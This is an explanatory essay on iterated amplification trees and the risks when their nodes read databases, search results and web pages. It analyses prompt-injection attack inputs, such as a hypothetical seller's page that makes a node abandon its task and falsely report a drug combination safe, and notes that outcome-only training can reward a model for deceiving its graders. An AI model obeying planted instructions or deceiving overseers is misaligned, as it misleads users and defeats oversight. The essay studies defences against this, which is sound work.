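# Giving amplification trees search, tools and internet access, and whether they can trust what they read

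## Amplification trees and what changes when they read the outside world

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that no single person can carry out or judge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the idea in the mid-2010s, and he and two colleagues at OpenAI published a first test of it in 2018. The method splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to copies of a reasoner that people already trust. The copies may split their questions further, and their answers are combined to answer the original question. Together the reasoners form an amplification tree, in which each reasoner is a node and a node that answers without delegating is a leaf. Supporters hope that the tree can solve problems no single node could, and that it will be as well-meaning as its nodes.

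Whether an amplification tree stays well-meaning depends on what its nodes read. In the simplest version, a node reads only text that the user or another node wrote. But many useful questions depend on facts that neither the user nor the nodes have. Those facts are in databases, search results and web pages, and strangers wrote most of these sources for their own purposes.

### HCH, amplification and distillation

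The ideal form of the tree is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) imagines a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano offered this as the most precise definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgment, but said it had plenty of problems.

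Nothing in the definition makes the process stop. If Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the copy he consults does the same, and so on without end. In a comment on the post, Vaniver replied that the outcome depends on Hugh's policy. A sensible Hugh answers what he can and divides the rest into smaller questions. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from three lemmas, and ask copies to prove them. The copy who receives the first lemma asks for smaller ones, until some copy far down writes out a proof.

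No one knows how far this could go. Another commenter asked about a tree of ten levels in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, which adds up to about three million years of thinking. Christiano thought it might start without calculus and work out general relativity, at least if people could pass on references to long texts without reading them, but he added that most people were less optimistic.

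Nobody can hire that many people, so the practical proposal is to train a model to stand in for them. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) write H for the human expert, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. In the amplification step, the expert takes a question Q, writes a subquestion Q₁ and receives the model's answer A₁ = X(Q₁). After k such rounds, the expert writes a final answer A. In the distillation step, the model learns to predict A directly from Q, without the subquestions. The expert then has a slightly better assistant and takes on slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* describes the same loop as building up a training signal from small tasks to larger ones. If all goes well, the model ends up giving the answers that an enormous team of copies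 of H would have given, though not necessarily in the same way, since training discards the tree.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that splits questions up, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. A hand-written algorithm took the human's place, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether people can split up real questions, as the researchers acknowledge. It also didn't test how the model handles unreliable sources, because facts entered through "primitive questions", such as whether a link joins two given points, which always received the correct answer immediately.

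### One question in three levels

Take the question whether drug X is safe to take with drug Y, where X and Y stand for two imaginary medicines. Christiano and colleagues sketched a tree for comparing two designs of a public transit system, and the same pattern fits here:

- Is drug X safe to take with drug Y?
  - Does Y change the level of X in the blood?
    - Which enzyme breaks down X?
    - Does Y block that enzyme?
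  - Do the two drugs have side effects that add up?
    - What does X do to the heartbeat?
    - What does Y do to the heartbeat?
  - Has the combination harmed patients?
    - What have doctors and regulators reported?
    - How many people take both drugs?

The tree has ten nodes. Questions travel down and answers travel up. The leaf that researches the enzyme doesn't have to be told why the question was asked, and its answer can be used at the top node without any knowledge of biochemistry. The top node does have to supply a value judgement, because somebody must decide how much risk still counts as safe.

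A node that has studied pharmacology can answer some of these questions by reasoning. But it can't deduce what doctors have reported, because those reports record events that the node must either already know about or look up.

### The safety argument

The case for trusting the tree is an induction on its height. Call an answer helpful if it comes from an honest effort to do what the asker wants, which includes admitting ignorance. This is a weaker property than being right. The argument has three premises:

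1. Effort: each node tries to help, provided that it sees only inputs it can handle.
2. Inputs: each node sees only inputs it can handle.
3. Combination: when a node that tries to help combines helpful answers from below, the result is helpful too.

A single leaf is a tree of height one, and its answer is helpful by the effort and input premises. Suppose every tree of height n gives helpful answers. A tree of height n + 1 adds one node on top of such trees. That node receives inputs it can handle, so it tries to help, and the whole tree gives a helpful answer by the combination premise. Trees of every height therefore give helpful answers. If distillation preserves this helpfulness, the trained model is helpful too and can serve as the trusted reasoner in the next round.

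The combination premise is open to dispute even when the tree reads no outside text. One node might ask what the user wants, and another might ask which action best serves those wants. Both questions are harmless, but together they can produce a system that pursues its own guess about the user's wishes and no longer takes correction. Outside text instead breaks the input premise, which seems to need almost no argument in a closed tree.

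The reason is that every text in a closed tree has a known author. If the user's question is harmless, the top node tries to get an honest answer by writing subquestions that a copy of itself can manage, and the copies do the same. The answers that come back up are also written by nodes that are trying to help, so no node is looking for words that would mislead a reader. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a related point about optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a system searches for outputs that score well. A hard search can find text that works on its reader for bad reasons. The essay suggests that, in the best case, the designers of an amplification scheme could steer that pressure away from inputs that might be adversarial.

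Even in a closed tree, the premise is not fully guaranteed. Christiano's earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* warns that a node which searches through every possible answer may find one that is very persuasive but inaccurate. It also describes an extreme case, an answer V such that anyone who reads it gives V as their own answer to whatever they were working on. Christiano thought this unlikely, but he allowed that weaker effects of this kind might spread through a network of related questions, and he hoped that very close scrutiny would catch them. These dangers arise inside the tree, from exhaustive search or from questions that loop back on themselves, and the designers can forbid both.

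They have no such control over the author of a web page, who may not want to help, may have spent months on the page, and may know what sort of reader to expect. No premise of the argument constrains what that author writes. If the text makes a leaf stop trying to help, the leaf's answer still goes up to a parent that treats it as honest work from a trusted copy. The induction then fails at its base case, so the argument no longer holds for the levels above.

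Even very able nodes may not be able to handle everything they read. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) reports that all machine learning systems of the time were vulnerable to adversarial attack, including ones that played a game at a superhuman level. Skill on average inputs did not seem to bring resistance to the worst ones automatically. Whether defences have caught up since then is an empirical question, but the input premise still needs its own argument because ability does not guarantee it.

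### The closed tree as a simplification

*Implementing our considered judgment* defines Christiano's considered judgment about a question as whatever he would answer after a few days of work with his normal tools of reasoning, programming, experimentation and conversation. He can also consult an oracle J, which returns his considered judgment on any other question. If R[J] is the way he answers questions when he can consult J, then J reflects his considered judgment exactly when J = R[J], that is, when further reflection changes nothing. Talking to a friend or running an experiment would bring in outside information, so the closed tree is a later simplification that makes the safety argument easier to state.

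The essay also considers factual questions. Christiano's considered judgment about the exact weight of Mars is accurate only if he has the information or can collect it in the time available. He doubted that this was a real drawback, because when a machine asks "What should I do?", the answer can be to run an experiment, which the machine would have had to run anyway.

That reply works for the question about the weight of Mars, but less well for the one about the drugs. A closed tree with no knowledge of pharmacology could sensibly answer "look up what the regulator has published", but somebody then has to read it. If the published text comes back into the tree as part of a new question, outside text has entered at the top instead of at a leaf, and the input premise has the same problem.

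### Four kinds of access

Ought, a non-profit, studied how to divide up thinking among many people. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* also starts with the closed case, where the tree interacts with the world only through its final answer, and then considers ways to open it. For safety, it helps to separate four kinds of access by who controls the text a node reads.

| Access | Use on the drug question | Who controls the text |
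|---|---|---|
| Calculator or code | Work out how far the level of X rises if Y halves its breakdown | The node that wrote the program, and the makers of the tool |
| Frozen database | Look up X in a copy of a drug register from a fixed date | The compilers and their contributors, up to that date |
| Live search | Search the web for reports on X and Y together | Anyone who can publish a page, and the company that ranks the results |
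| Web access with the power to act | Fill in a pharmacy's form, write to a doctor, place an order | Anyone whose site the node visits or who replies to it |

Running code is the mildest case as long as the program works only on what the node gave it. Ought lists scratchpads for computation and virtual machines among the possible workspaces, but a virtual machine with a network connection belongs further down the table.

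A frozen database always returns the same answer to the same query, so one node can repeat another's lookup. Designers can also inspect the database before any node reads it. An adversary can plant material only before the database is frozen, but anything planted by then stays in it.

Live search removes that deadline, so an adversary can watch which questions people ask and publish a page to suit. Ought thought it acceptable to treat queries to Google and Wikipedia as fixed functions when the information changes slowly relative to the tree's running time. This is a sound way to keep information consistent between nodes that search an hour apart. However, it doesn't address who wrote a page, and a page that stays unchanged for a year can still be false.

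Letting nodes act on the outside world also increases the harm a failure can do. Ought noted that nodes with direct access to a changing world would interfere with each other, and described two remedies. One gives a token for the outside resource to a single node at a time, and each message uses up the token. The other collects everything observed so far and reruns the whole tree whenever something new arrives. Both prevent interference, but neither protects nodes from a hostile reply or limits the harm from a failure. A leaf that can only read can at worst send a bad answer to its parent, which may catch it. If the leaf can place an order, the order may go through before any node above has looked at the answer.

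### Misleading sources and attack inputs

An outside source is anything a node reads that neither the user nor another node wrote. Such a source can do two kinds of damage. A misleading source has false or slanted content, which an honest node may believe while still trying to help. The effort premise still holds in that case, but the node gives a wrong answer and the tree ends up mistaken about a fact. An attack input is text that makes a node stop trying to help. With language models, the familiar form is prompt injection, where someone places instructions in material the model was only meant to read. Either kind may be a poisoned source, which is an outside source that an adversary planted or altered.

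The line between being misled and no longer cooperating is not always sharp. A long, clever argument might persuade a conscientious person that sabotaging the project is right, and that person would be doing both. In most cases, though, the difference matters a good deal, because a node that is merely wrong will still answer follow-up questions honestly and change its mind if another node shows it better evidence.

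Both threats defeat the most natural safeguard, which is to ask several copies and compare. Reliability amplification is the name for combining reasoners that fail at random into a group that fails less often. A tree badly needs something of the sort. If each of the ten nodes in the drug tree goes wrong once in a hundred times, and one bad node is enough to spoil the answer, the tree goes wrong almost one time in ten. Now put three copies at every node and let the majority decide. If each fails independently with probability p, the majority fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, which for p = 0.01 is about three in ten thousand. (Real questions have many acceptable answers, so the copies would also have to discuss their proposals and agree on one, which is harder than counting votes.)

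The formula assumes that copies fail independently, but copies that read the same harmful page do not, because they have the same knowledge and weak spots. If a page causes a given reasoner to fail nine times in ten, then p = 0.9 and the majority of three copies fails about 97 times in a hundred, which is worse than relying on one copy. Dung and Mai argue more generally that the value of having several layers of protection against AI safety failures depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. They discuss alignment techniques, which differ from one another, whereas identical copies reading the same material are close to the extreme case of correlated failure.

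The harder task, security amplification, is to combine reasoners into a group for which a harmful input is harder to find than for any one of them. Adding more copies will not achieve this, so what each copy reads has to change. The best-known proposal gives each copy only small, simple pieces of the input, on the argument that an attack needs a certain amount of complexity to work.

### Four pages on the drug question

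To apply these distinctions to the drug question, suppose that Y slows the breakdown of X, and that at the usual doses X builds up enough to disturb some patients' heartbeats. The right answer is that people should not take the two together without a lower dose and a doctor's advice. A live search returns four pages.

One is the regulator's, which carries a short warning against the combination at the usual doses. The warning is correct but gives no figures and cites no study.

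Another is a journal article about a study that gave both drugs to twelve volunteers. The level of X in their blood doubled, and nobody fell ill. Every sentence in the article is true, but a hasty reader could still conclude that the combination is harmless. Twelve healthy volunteers are too few to show a harm that affects some patients.

On a patient forum, forty people write that they have taken X and Y for years without trouble, and one describes fainting. People who came to harm, or who gave up one of the drugs early, are less likely to post there, so the forum is misleading even though everyone posting is honest and no adversary is involved.

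The fourth page comes from someone who profits from sales of Y and has copied the look of a medical reference site. In the plain version, the page claims that a large trial found the combination safe, but the trial never took place. A leaf that accepts the claim sends up an honest but false report, and a node above can compare that report with the regulator's warning and ask where the trial was published. In the hostile version, the page also contains an attack input, and a leaf that reads it drops its task and reports that the combination is safe and needs no further checking. Three more copies sent to the same page will probably return the same kind of report.

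In the hostile version, the adversary controls one answer in four if each page goes to a separate leaf. But if a single leaf reads all four pages and sends up a summary, the regulator's warning may never reach the top of the tree.

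## Proposals and systems that give trees databases, search and web access

The first trained amplification tree had no web access and took its facts from tables that the experimenters had filled in themselves. Later proposals and products moved towards the open web, where it is harder to know who wrote what a node reads, and they did not always add stronger checks.

### Facts that were correct by construction

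Each problem in the 2018 experiment came with a context, a collection of facts too large for the expert to read at once. In the network problem it was a list of 128 one-way links between 64 points. The expert never saw the list. Besides asking whether a link joined two points, it could look up a random neighbour of a point. Everything else it had to ask the model. Christiano and colleagues gave the other four problems the same structure:

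- Follow one item through k rounds of the same shuffle of 64 items. A lookup shows where a single round takes an item.
- Work out a variable from 64 definitions that refer to each other. A lookup shows one definition, or one entry in a table of values.
- Add up a function over every six-digit binary string that fits a pattern. A lookup gives the value for one string.
- Find the label of the group to which a point belongs, among several separate groups of linked points. A lookup returns a neighbour, a point's own label if it has one, or whether two points are connected.

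In the shuffle, σ(x) is the place where one round takes x, and σᵏ(x) is the place where k rounds take it. The expert splits an even number of rounds in half, since σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). An odd number leaves one extra round, which the expert looks up. For example, to follow an item through six rounds, the expert asks the model where three rounds take it, and then where three more take it from there.

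The tree depends heavily on correct lookups, which is easy to miss because they never fail. Written out in full, 63 rounds take 63 lookups, each starting where the last one ended. If 1% of lookups were false, at least one of the 63 would be wrong about 47% of the time (1 − 0.99⁶³), and the tree would then almost always end on the wrong item.

The experimenters guarded against bad answers from the model, which begins training by answering at random. Suppose the expert wants the distance from x to y. It first looks up whether a link joins them directly, in which case the distance is 1. If not, it asks the model for the first point z on the way to y, then looks up whether z is next to x. If it isn't, the expert returns a question mark instead of a number. If it is, the expert asks the model for the distance from z to y and adds one. This check works only because the list of links is never wrong,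 so the lookups can serve as a trust anchor, a source that the tree uses without further checking.

Even with perfect facts, the expert and model together were slightly less accurate on questions of depth d + 1 than the model alone was at depth d, because an answer at the higher level depends on several correct answers from below. Training also took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on the correct answers.

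The expert read only questions, answers and single facts, but the model processed the entire context before it answered. This was harmless in the experiment, where each fact was at most eight symbols long and no adversary had written any of them. The difference would matter with real documents, because limiting what the overseer reads doesn't automatically limit what the trained model processes.

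### Dictionaries and databases

In Christiano's proposal for security amplification, each node sees only small pieces of the input and so loses some human skills, such as his example of translation. If no node may read a whole French sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds of amplification the tree may have no knowledge of French left. It could then do no better than recommend looking the words up in a dictionary. Christiano thought this might be acceptable if the tree learned a good policy for using what it found in its surroundings, including the knowledge of human experts. He conceded that the tree would have to weigh the benefit of outside facts against the risk of using them, so the danger would remain, though perhaps as a separate problem from training the model.

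The outside resource can also be a person. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives the example of human translators, provided the tree understands how to use their information safely. A dictionary is much easier to make safe. Its compilers finished it before anyone asked the question, designers can inspect it, and each lookup returns a line or two. A translator reads the user's text and writes a reply to fit it, so a dishonest translator could tailor every reply to its reader.

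Wei Dai, whose comments helped change Saunders's picture of the method, asked how such a tree could match a machine translator trained on pairs of sentences. The only way he could think of was for the person to work through the translator's neural network by hand, as a "human transistor", ignoring everything they knew about either language.

Christiano answered with a tree that turns the source text into a representation of its meaning, then turns that into the target language. One node might check whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, another might look up sentences in a database that use a similar construction, and a third might test whether a proposed meaning fits those sentences. Wei Dai gave him an ambiguous sentence about unruly children who couldn't sit still. Christiano's tree cuts the sentence in two at each possible place, lists plausible meanings for both halves, and compares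 the ways they might combine. He suspected that it would miss the less obvious reading unless it searched a very large database of usage or looked deliberately for nearby meanings. The database therefore supplies knowledge that the nodes don't have, and they can't easily tell when it is wrong.

Wei Dai objected more broadly to learning from outside sources, but here he asked how the tree would recover from a mistake. If the whole field of linguistics had some concept wrong, every copy of the expert would share the error. Another participant replied with an example in which a node about to move a vase searches the tree's database for anything relevant, finds nothing, and breaks the vase. The tree then works out what knowledge would have led to a better decision and records that vases are breakable, so the same search returns a warning next time. In this version the tree writes its own database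 and corrects it after seeing the results of its actions. That is a reasonable way to learn about vases, but a poor one for the drug question, where the tree would learn of its mistake from damage to a patient's heart. It was also unclear whether the tree could find the missing knowledge in a reasonable time, since each node understands only a small part of the original decision. Christiano didn't expect to trace errors this way. He would add each failure to a stock of experience and trust the tree to make better use of it later.

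In the same discussion, Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could train separate models directly on measurements of, for instance, molecular properties, and let the tree consult them in the next round. Christiano thought a design might end up looking like that, though he expected to find more natural ones. He added that the tree would probably have to reproduce or verify most of the reasoning that such a model does implicitly. Even if the measurements are sound, the model may have learned something from them that no node can inspect.

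In all of these proposals, the expert is one person. Joe Collman, in a later forum discussion, thought this was misleading for any real system. "H" would probably be a group of researchers with software and ways to consult outsiders, so the letter is better read as "human process" than as "human". Such a group could telephone the regulator about drugs X and Y and ask a pharmacologist how to interpret a study of twelve volunteers. The person Collman was replying to acknowledged that a group with rules and research tools might resist dangerous ideas better than an individual. The group would also receive more messages from outside, and the safety argument would then depend on how carefully the group reads them.

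### Scientific papers, one at a time

Ought built trees that answer questions from published research. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes work for Elicit, Ought's research assistant for reading scientific literature. A developer starts by splitting the task into simple steps. To find out which placebo a trial used, for example, one call to a language model finds the most relevant section of the paper and a second call describes the placebo from it. The developer runs this on papers for which people have already written down the right answer. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks for the cause with a tool called ICE, which displays the input and output of every call. The first call may have picked the wrong section, or the second may have described the placebo wrongly from the right one. The developer repairs that step, often by splitting it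 again, and repeats the process. One such repair is to list the experiments in the paper first and then ask whether each one used a placebo.

Accuracy on papers held back for testing rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo, from 53% to 70% for judging how well participants had kept to a medical treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about language-processing papers in the QASPER collection. The baselines were simpler programs with less splitting. The gains don't isolate the effect of splitting, because the developers also rewrote prompts and changed settings when a step failed. Reppert and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to helping the model make better use of long documents.

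An answer counted as correct on the placebo task if it matched what the paper reported, so it would be marked correct even if the trial were fraudulent. On the drug question, a system that read the twelve-volunteer study perfectly could still give the user the wrong idea. The adherence task comes closer to judging a study, since a trial gives weaker evidence when participants skip their pills, but the system can still only rely on what the people who ran the trial reported.

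Still, scientific papers are a fairly protected outside source because, unlike search results, they usually name their authors, change little after publication, and are rarely written with a question-answering program in mind.

### Search results in the prompt

Ought also published *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022), a tutorial for programmers on building small trees out of language model calls. It covers recursive question-answering, debate and answer verification, among other techniques. One chapter, *Web search*, shows how to connect the model to Google.

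The chapter begins by asking a model who is president of the United States, a question it can't reliably answer from memory. The model named Donald Trump, although Joe Biden had succeeded him in January 2021. The program then searched Google for the question and put the title, link and short extract of each result in the prompt above the question. This time the model correctly named Biden. One of the five results was an archived White House page that still described Trump as president. The page was out of date rather than deceptive, but the program gave it the same standing as the other results, so the model had to resolve the conflict itself, which it did in this case.

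A second version lets the model choose its own search terms. When asked to use the weather to estimate how many people went to the beach in San Francisco on a certain day in September 2022, it searched for the beach weather on that date. It then answered that it couldn't find an exact figure but that the beaches would be busy. Choosing the query is a simple form of decomposition, since the model splits the question into looking up the weather and reasoning from it about the crowd. The answer also depends on which strangers' pages Google returns for the model's query.

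The program's only filter drops results that lack a title, a link or an extract. The Primer teaches ways to verify answers, but this recipe doesn't use them. That is reasonable for a teaching example, and the short extracts limit how much of each page the model reads. The exercises at the end remove that limit. They ask the reader to add the full text of the first page, and then to let the model choose which results to open. On the drug question, such a program would show the model the regulator's warning next to the page from the seller of Y, without indicating which to prefer.

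### Research agents on the live web

By 2025 companies were selling systems like this. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a Claude feature that researches questions for users. An agent here is a language model that uses tools repeatedly until it has finished. A lead agent makes a plan and creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, each with its own task. The subagents can search the web, the user's Google Workspace and any other connected service. Each reads in its own context window, the text a model can take in at once, and sends back only its condensed findings. The lead agent then writes an answer or creates more subagents. At the end, another agent goes through the documents and adds a citation to each claim.

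The multi-agent system, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. For example, it could list all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and did not find the answer. However, much of the advantage may come from reading more. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information, the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) explained 80% of the variation in performance. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. The result is good evidence that a tree can find more on the web, but much weaker evidence that it is better at judging what it finds.

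Human testers noticed that early versions of the agents kept choosing content farms, sites written to rank highly in search engines, over academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower. The automated tests had missed this. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the agents' instructions and reports that it helped.

The main automated check was a language model that graded each report on whether its claims matched the sources, whether the citations supported those claims, whether the report was complete, whether it relied on primary sources, and whether the agents had used their tools sensibly. Factual accuracy on this scale means agreement with the source. If a seller claims on its page that a large trial found X and Y safe together, a report that repeats the claim and cites the page can pass on both accuracy and citations. Only the check on source quality could mark it down. None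 of these checks targets attack inputs, whereas designs built for security are based on the assumption that some page will contain one.

The lead agent has limited ability to notice that a subagent has gone wrong, because it waits for a whole batch to finish and can't steer the subagents while they work. Anthropic also recommends that subagents save some kinds of output to files and pass back only a reference, so that details aren't lost in retelling. This resembles Christiano's suggestion that people in a tree might pass on long texts without reading them. In both cases, fewer nodes read the text on the way up, which keeps it intact but also gives fewer nodes a chance to object to it.

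Other designs control what each node sees, wherever the text came from. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long input outside the model, which uses code to examine pieces of it and calls further copies of a model on them. A successor, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (September 2026), builds on work by Yang and colleagues from the same year and defines the visible text exactly. Let x be everything the system has written so far. An ordinary language model bases its next token on all of x. A recursive model keeps a stack of frames, one for each unfinished subproblem, and bases its next token on Π(x), the text of the top frame alone. To solve a subproblem, it opens a new frame. The model instance in that frame answers directly or opens further frames, and only its answer goes back to the frame below.

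HCH has the same rule, since Hugh receives a copy's answer but not the work behind it. Suppose a child frame reads the forty-one posts on the patient forum and returns "one report of fainting". The parent never sees the posts, so an attack input hidden among them can't reach it directly. But the rule doesn't limit what a compromised child can write in its answer, and a parent that sees only those four words can't tell how well the child read the forum.

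### Nodes that are models instead of trusted people

The reason to trust an HCH node is that it answers as Hugh would, and somebody already trusts Hugh. The working systems keep HCH's division of labour but replace the person.

| Design | Who splits the question | Who answers the parts | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | Hugh | Copies of Hugh | Unlimited |
| Christiano and colleagues | A hand-written algorithm, then a model that imitates it | The model in training | One level per round, deeper through repeated training |
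| Reppert and colleagues | A developer in advance, with occasional choices by the model | A language model | Set by the program |
| Ought's search recipe | A language model, which writes one query | Google | One lookup |
| Anthropic | The lead agent | Subagents with their own instructions | One level, in repeated rounds |
| *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* | The model | Further instances of the model | As deep as the model goes |

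Replacing Hugh with a model weakens two premises of the safety argument, even if none of the pages it reads are hostile. People can accept the effort premise for Hugh based on what they know of his character, but for a model they have to rely on its training and on tests. Reppert and colleagues warn that training on outcomes alone can reward a model for deceiving the people who grade it, which is one reason they prefer to check each step.

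The combination premise is less secure for models too. Reppert and colleagues review a 2022 study by Press and colleagues, which found that language models got about 40% of composite questions wrong even when they had answered every subquestion correctly. Asking the models to reason step by step narrowed the gap, and today's models are far stronger, so the figure is out of date. But a node can combine answers incorrectly even when every leaf below it is right, and people who build such trees have to measure how often this happens.

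People also inspect individual nodes less than they once did. With ICE, a developer can open any call and read exactly what the model read. Anthropic can trace its agents' work to diagnose failures too, but to protect privacy it monitors their patterns of decisions without reading individual conversations. In normal use, then, no trusted person reads the web pages or the answers that subagents send up. The user sees the finished report and its citations, and is the only person who might open the seller's page and ask where the trial was published.

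## The case for limiting how much any one reasoner reads

In October 2016, Christiano proposed defending against hostile text by limiting how much of it any single node reads, as a route to security amplification. A tree can work through a long document while each node reads only a few words, which may be too few to contain an attack. He later gave a more formal argument for this approach.

He used "security" to mean the difficulty of finding an input that makes a reasoner behave badly. He preferred this to counting bad inputs, because an adversary doesn't choose inputs at random. One bad input in a trillion is dangerous if somebody can find it in an afternoon, but harmless in practice if finding it would take longer than any feasible search.

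Each round of amplification should multiply the work needed to find an attack. Ten rounds that each double the work make it about a thousand times greater, while ten rounds that each add a day of work add only ten days. The initial reasoner also needs to be fairly secure, since one that often fails on random inputs has little security to amplify. Christiano thought people were secure enough to serve as the starting point, because other people can't reliably exploit them.

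### The argument from complexity

Suppose every question has a complexity, and a group can split any question into simpler ones until it reaches "foundational" questions that are too simple to split further. Let k⁰ be the complexity of these foundational questions and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack on one reasoner. Christiano hopes that kᴬ > k⁰, which would make every foundational question safe.

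An input at least as complex as kᴬ, the complexity of the simplest attack on a single reasoner, may itself be an attack. The group splits such an input until every piece is simpler than kᴬ, so no node reads anything that could be an attack. Every node therefore keeps trying to help, even if the whole input would have corrupted a single reasoner. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on a member. The group can become a member of a larger group, which is harder still to attack, and after enough rounds no attack remains that anyone could feasibly find.

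This argument is attractive because it doesn't require the designers to know what the attacks are. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could secure a system against an adversary even slightly smarter than its designers, because the designers would have to find every weakness the adversary could find. Christiano set a lower bar and would have been satisfied with resisting adversaries no smarter than the best AI the available computing power could produce. But he also hoped to make all harmful inputs harder to find at once, including those no tester had discovered.

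The argument needs a way of splitting questions, a measure of complexity, and a reason to think that splitting always makes questions simpler. It also needs evidence that the simplest questions are safe, and a reason to think that a group behaves well when all its members do. Christiano addressed each point, though he considered several of his answers unfinished.

### Measuring complexity

To define complexity, Christiano imagined that somebody asks him to pick a question at random. He considers all the strategies he might use that aren't actively malicious, picks one of them at random, and follows it. He might type a random string, ask about something in his own life, or divide the possible questions into a hierarchy and toss a coin at each branch. Let µ(Q) be the probability that this procedure produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is then

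k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, complexity is measured in bits, so a question that the procedure produces once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits. Complexity in this sense is different from length and difficulty. A long question on a familiar subject can be simpler than a short string of odd characters. The question "Is every even number above two the sum of two primes?" is also fairly simple, although nobody had answered it when Christiano wrote.

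An adversary usually considers many possible inputs and favours the harmful ones. Let η(Q) be the probability that the adversary sends Q. The complexity of this strategy as a whole is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all Q. Roughly, it measures how many questions someone would have to draw from µ to get one that looks like the adversary's choice. A person who draws 1,000 questions and sends the most harmful one has applied about 10 bits of selection.

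One of the strategies in µ links complexity to splitting. Christiano supposed that half of the time, the procedure draws a random question and then one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. A subquestion that comes up under many questions is therefore likely to appear. His example is "when did [a] happen?", which might help to answer whether an event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu.

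Let Q′ be a subquestion, let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that lead to it, and suppose that each question has N subquestions. Then

µ(Q′) > Σᵢ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N.

The 2 is there because the procedure uses this strategy half of the time, and the N because it then picks one subquestion out of N. The inequality is strict because other strategies can produce Q′ as well. Now let Q be the actual parent of Q′, and let p = µ(Q) / Σᵢ µ(Qᵢ) be its share of the total, which is the chance of guessing the parent correctly from the subquestion alone. Substituting and taking logarithms gives

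k(Q′) < k(Q) + log 2N − log(1/p).

So the subquestion is certain to be simpler than its parent if log(1/p) is at least log(2N), which means p is at most 1/(2N). When N is 16, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

In the drug tree, "Which enzyme breaks down X?" could come from a question about X and Y, about X and alcohol, or about X in patients with liver disease. If it has 64 equally likely parents, it hides 6 bits, so it is at least 1 bit simpler than its parent. A question about a particular sentence on the seller's page hides much less. If it has only four equally likely parents, it hides 2 bits, and under the inequality it could be up to 3 bits more complex than its parent. This guarantee is weakest for questions about a specific document, and reading the web requires many of them.

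Christiano thought the real situation was better than the inequality suggests. Other strategies in µ also favour short and natural questions, and when the original question is itself uncertain, its subquestions have more possible parents. Even so, he was sure he hadn't found the right definition, and he thought a better one would need a way of splitting in which any small set of subquestions has a much larger set of possible parents. Nobody can compute µ, because it depends on everything one person might think of asking, so nobody can check whether a particular web page's complexity is below a safe limit. The derivation is most useful for showing that a splitting procedure must keep nodes from working out why they are being asked.

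### How many simple inputs could people test?

The argument fails if even the simplest questions include an attack. To estimate the danger, Christiano asked how many random questions a thoughtful AI researcher who knows about all the problems anyone has raised could face before one corrupted them.

He thought testers could simply search for attacks. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. He guessed that testers deliberately looking for attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as random sampling would. A year of work by ten people would therefore be equivalent to testing between 20 million and two billion random questions, so a test equivalent to 100 million seemed feasible.

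Christiano felt "pretty safe" relying on there being no attack among 10⁸ questions (about 27 bits) and "pretty unsafe" with a number like 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where between the two the attacks would begin. These figures are his intuitions about a careful human overseer, and they may not apply to a language model. But people could run the test he describes, and he expected that they could strengthen an overseer against whatever it found.

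### Meta-execution

Splitting up a hostile document is difficult because somebody has to read it to do so. Christiano's proposal, meta-execution, avoids this by letting nodes handle text they haven't looked at.

Its basic object is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents (copies of the reasoner). A node sees a pointer only as a label. On the drug question, the top node might see "Does [1] report harm to people who take [2] with [3]?", where [1] stands for a whole web page. The node can open a pointer to read the message behind it, create a new agent, send a message to an agent and read the reply, or finish by writing an answer. It could ask an agent for the first section of [1], receive the pointer [4], and pass [4] to another agent without opening it. Each action uses part of a fixed budget, and a node must give some of its budget to any agent it consults.

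Nodes can also limit the replies they receive. Christiano suggested that everything could ultimately be reduced to yes-or-no questions, and that a node that gets any other reply could ask again. To read a number, for instance, it would ask whether the number is zero, then whether it is even or odd, and so on.

Under this scheme, what a node reads depends partly on the adversary, who wrote the original input, and partly on the other nodes that break up and describe that input. Those nodes try to avoid passing on anything that a copy of themselves couldn't handle. The adversary has to get an attack through all their rewording, which should be harder than showing it to a reader directly.

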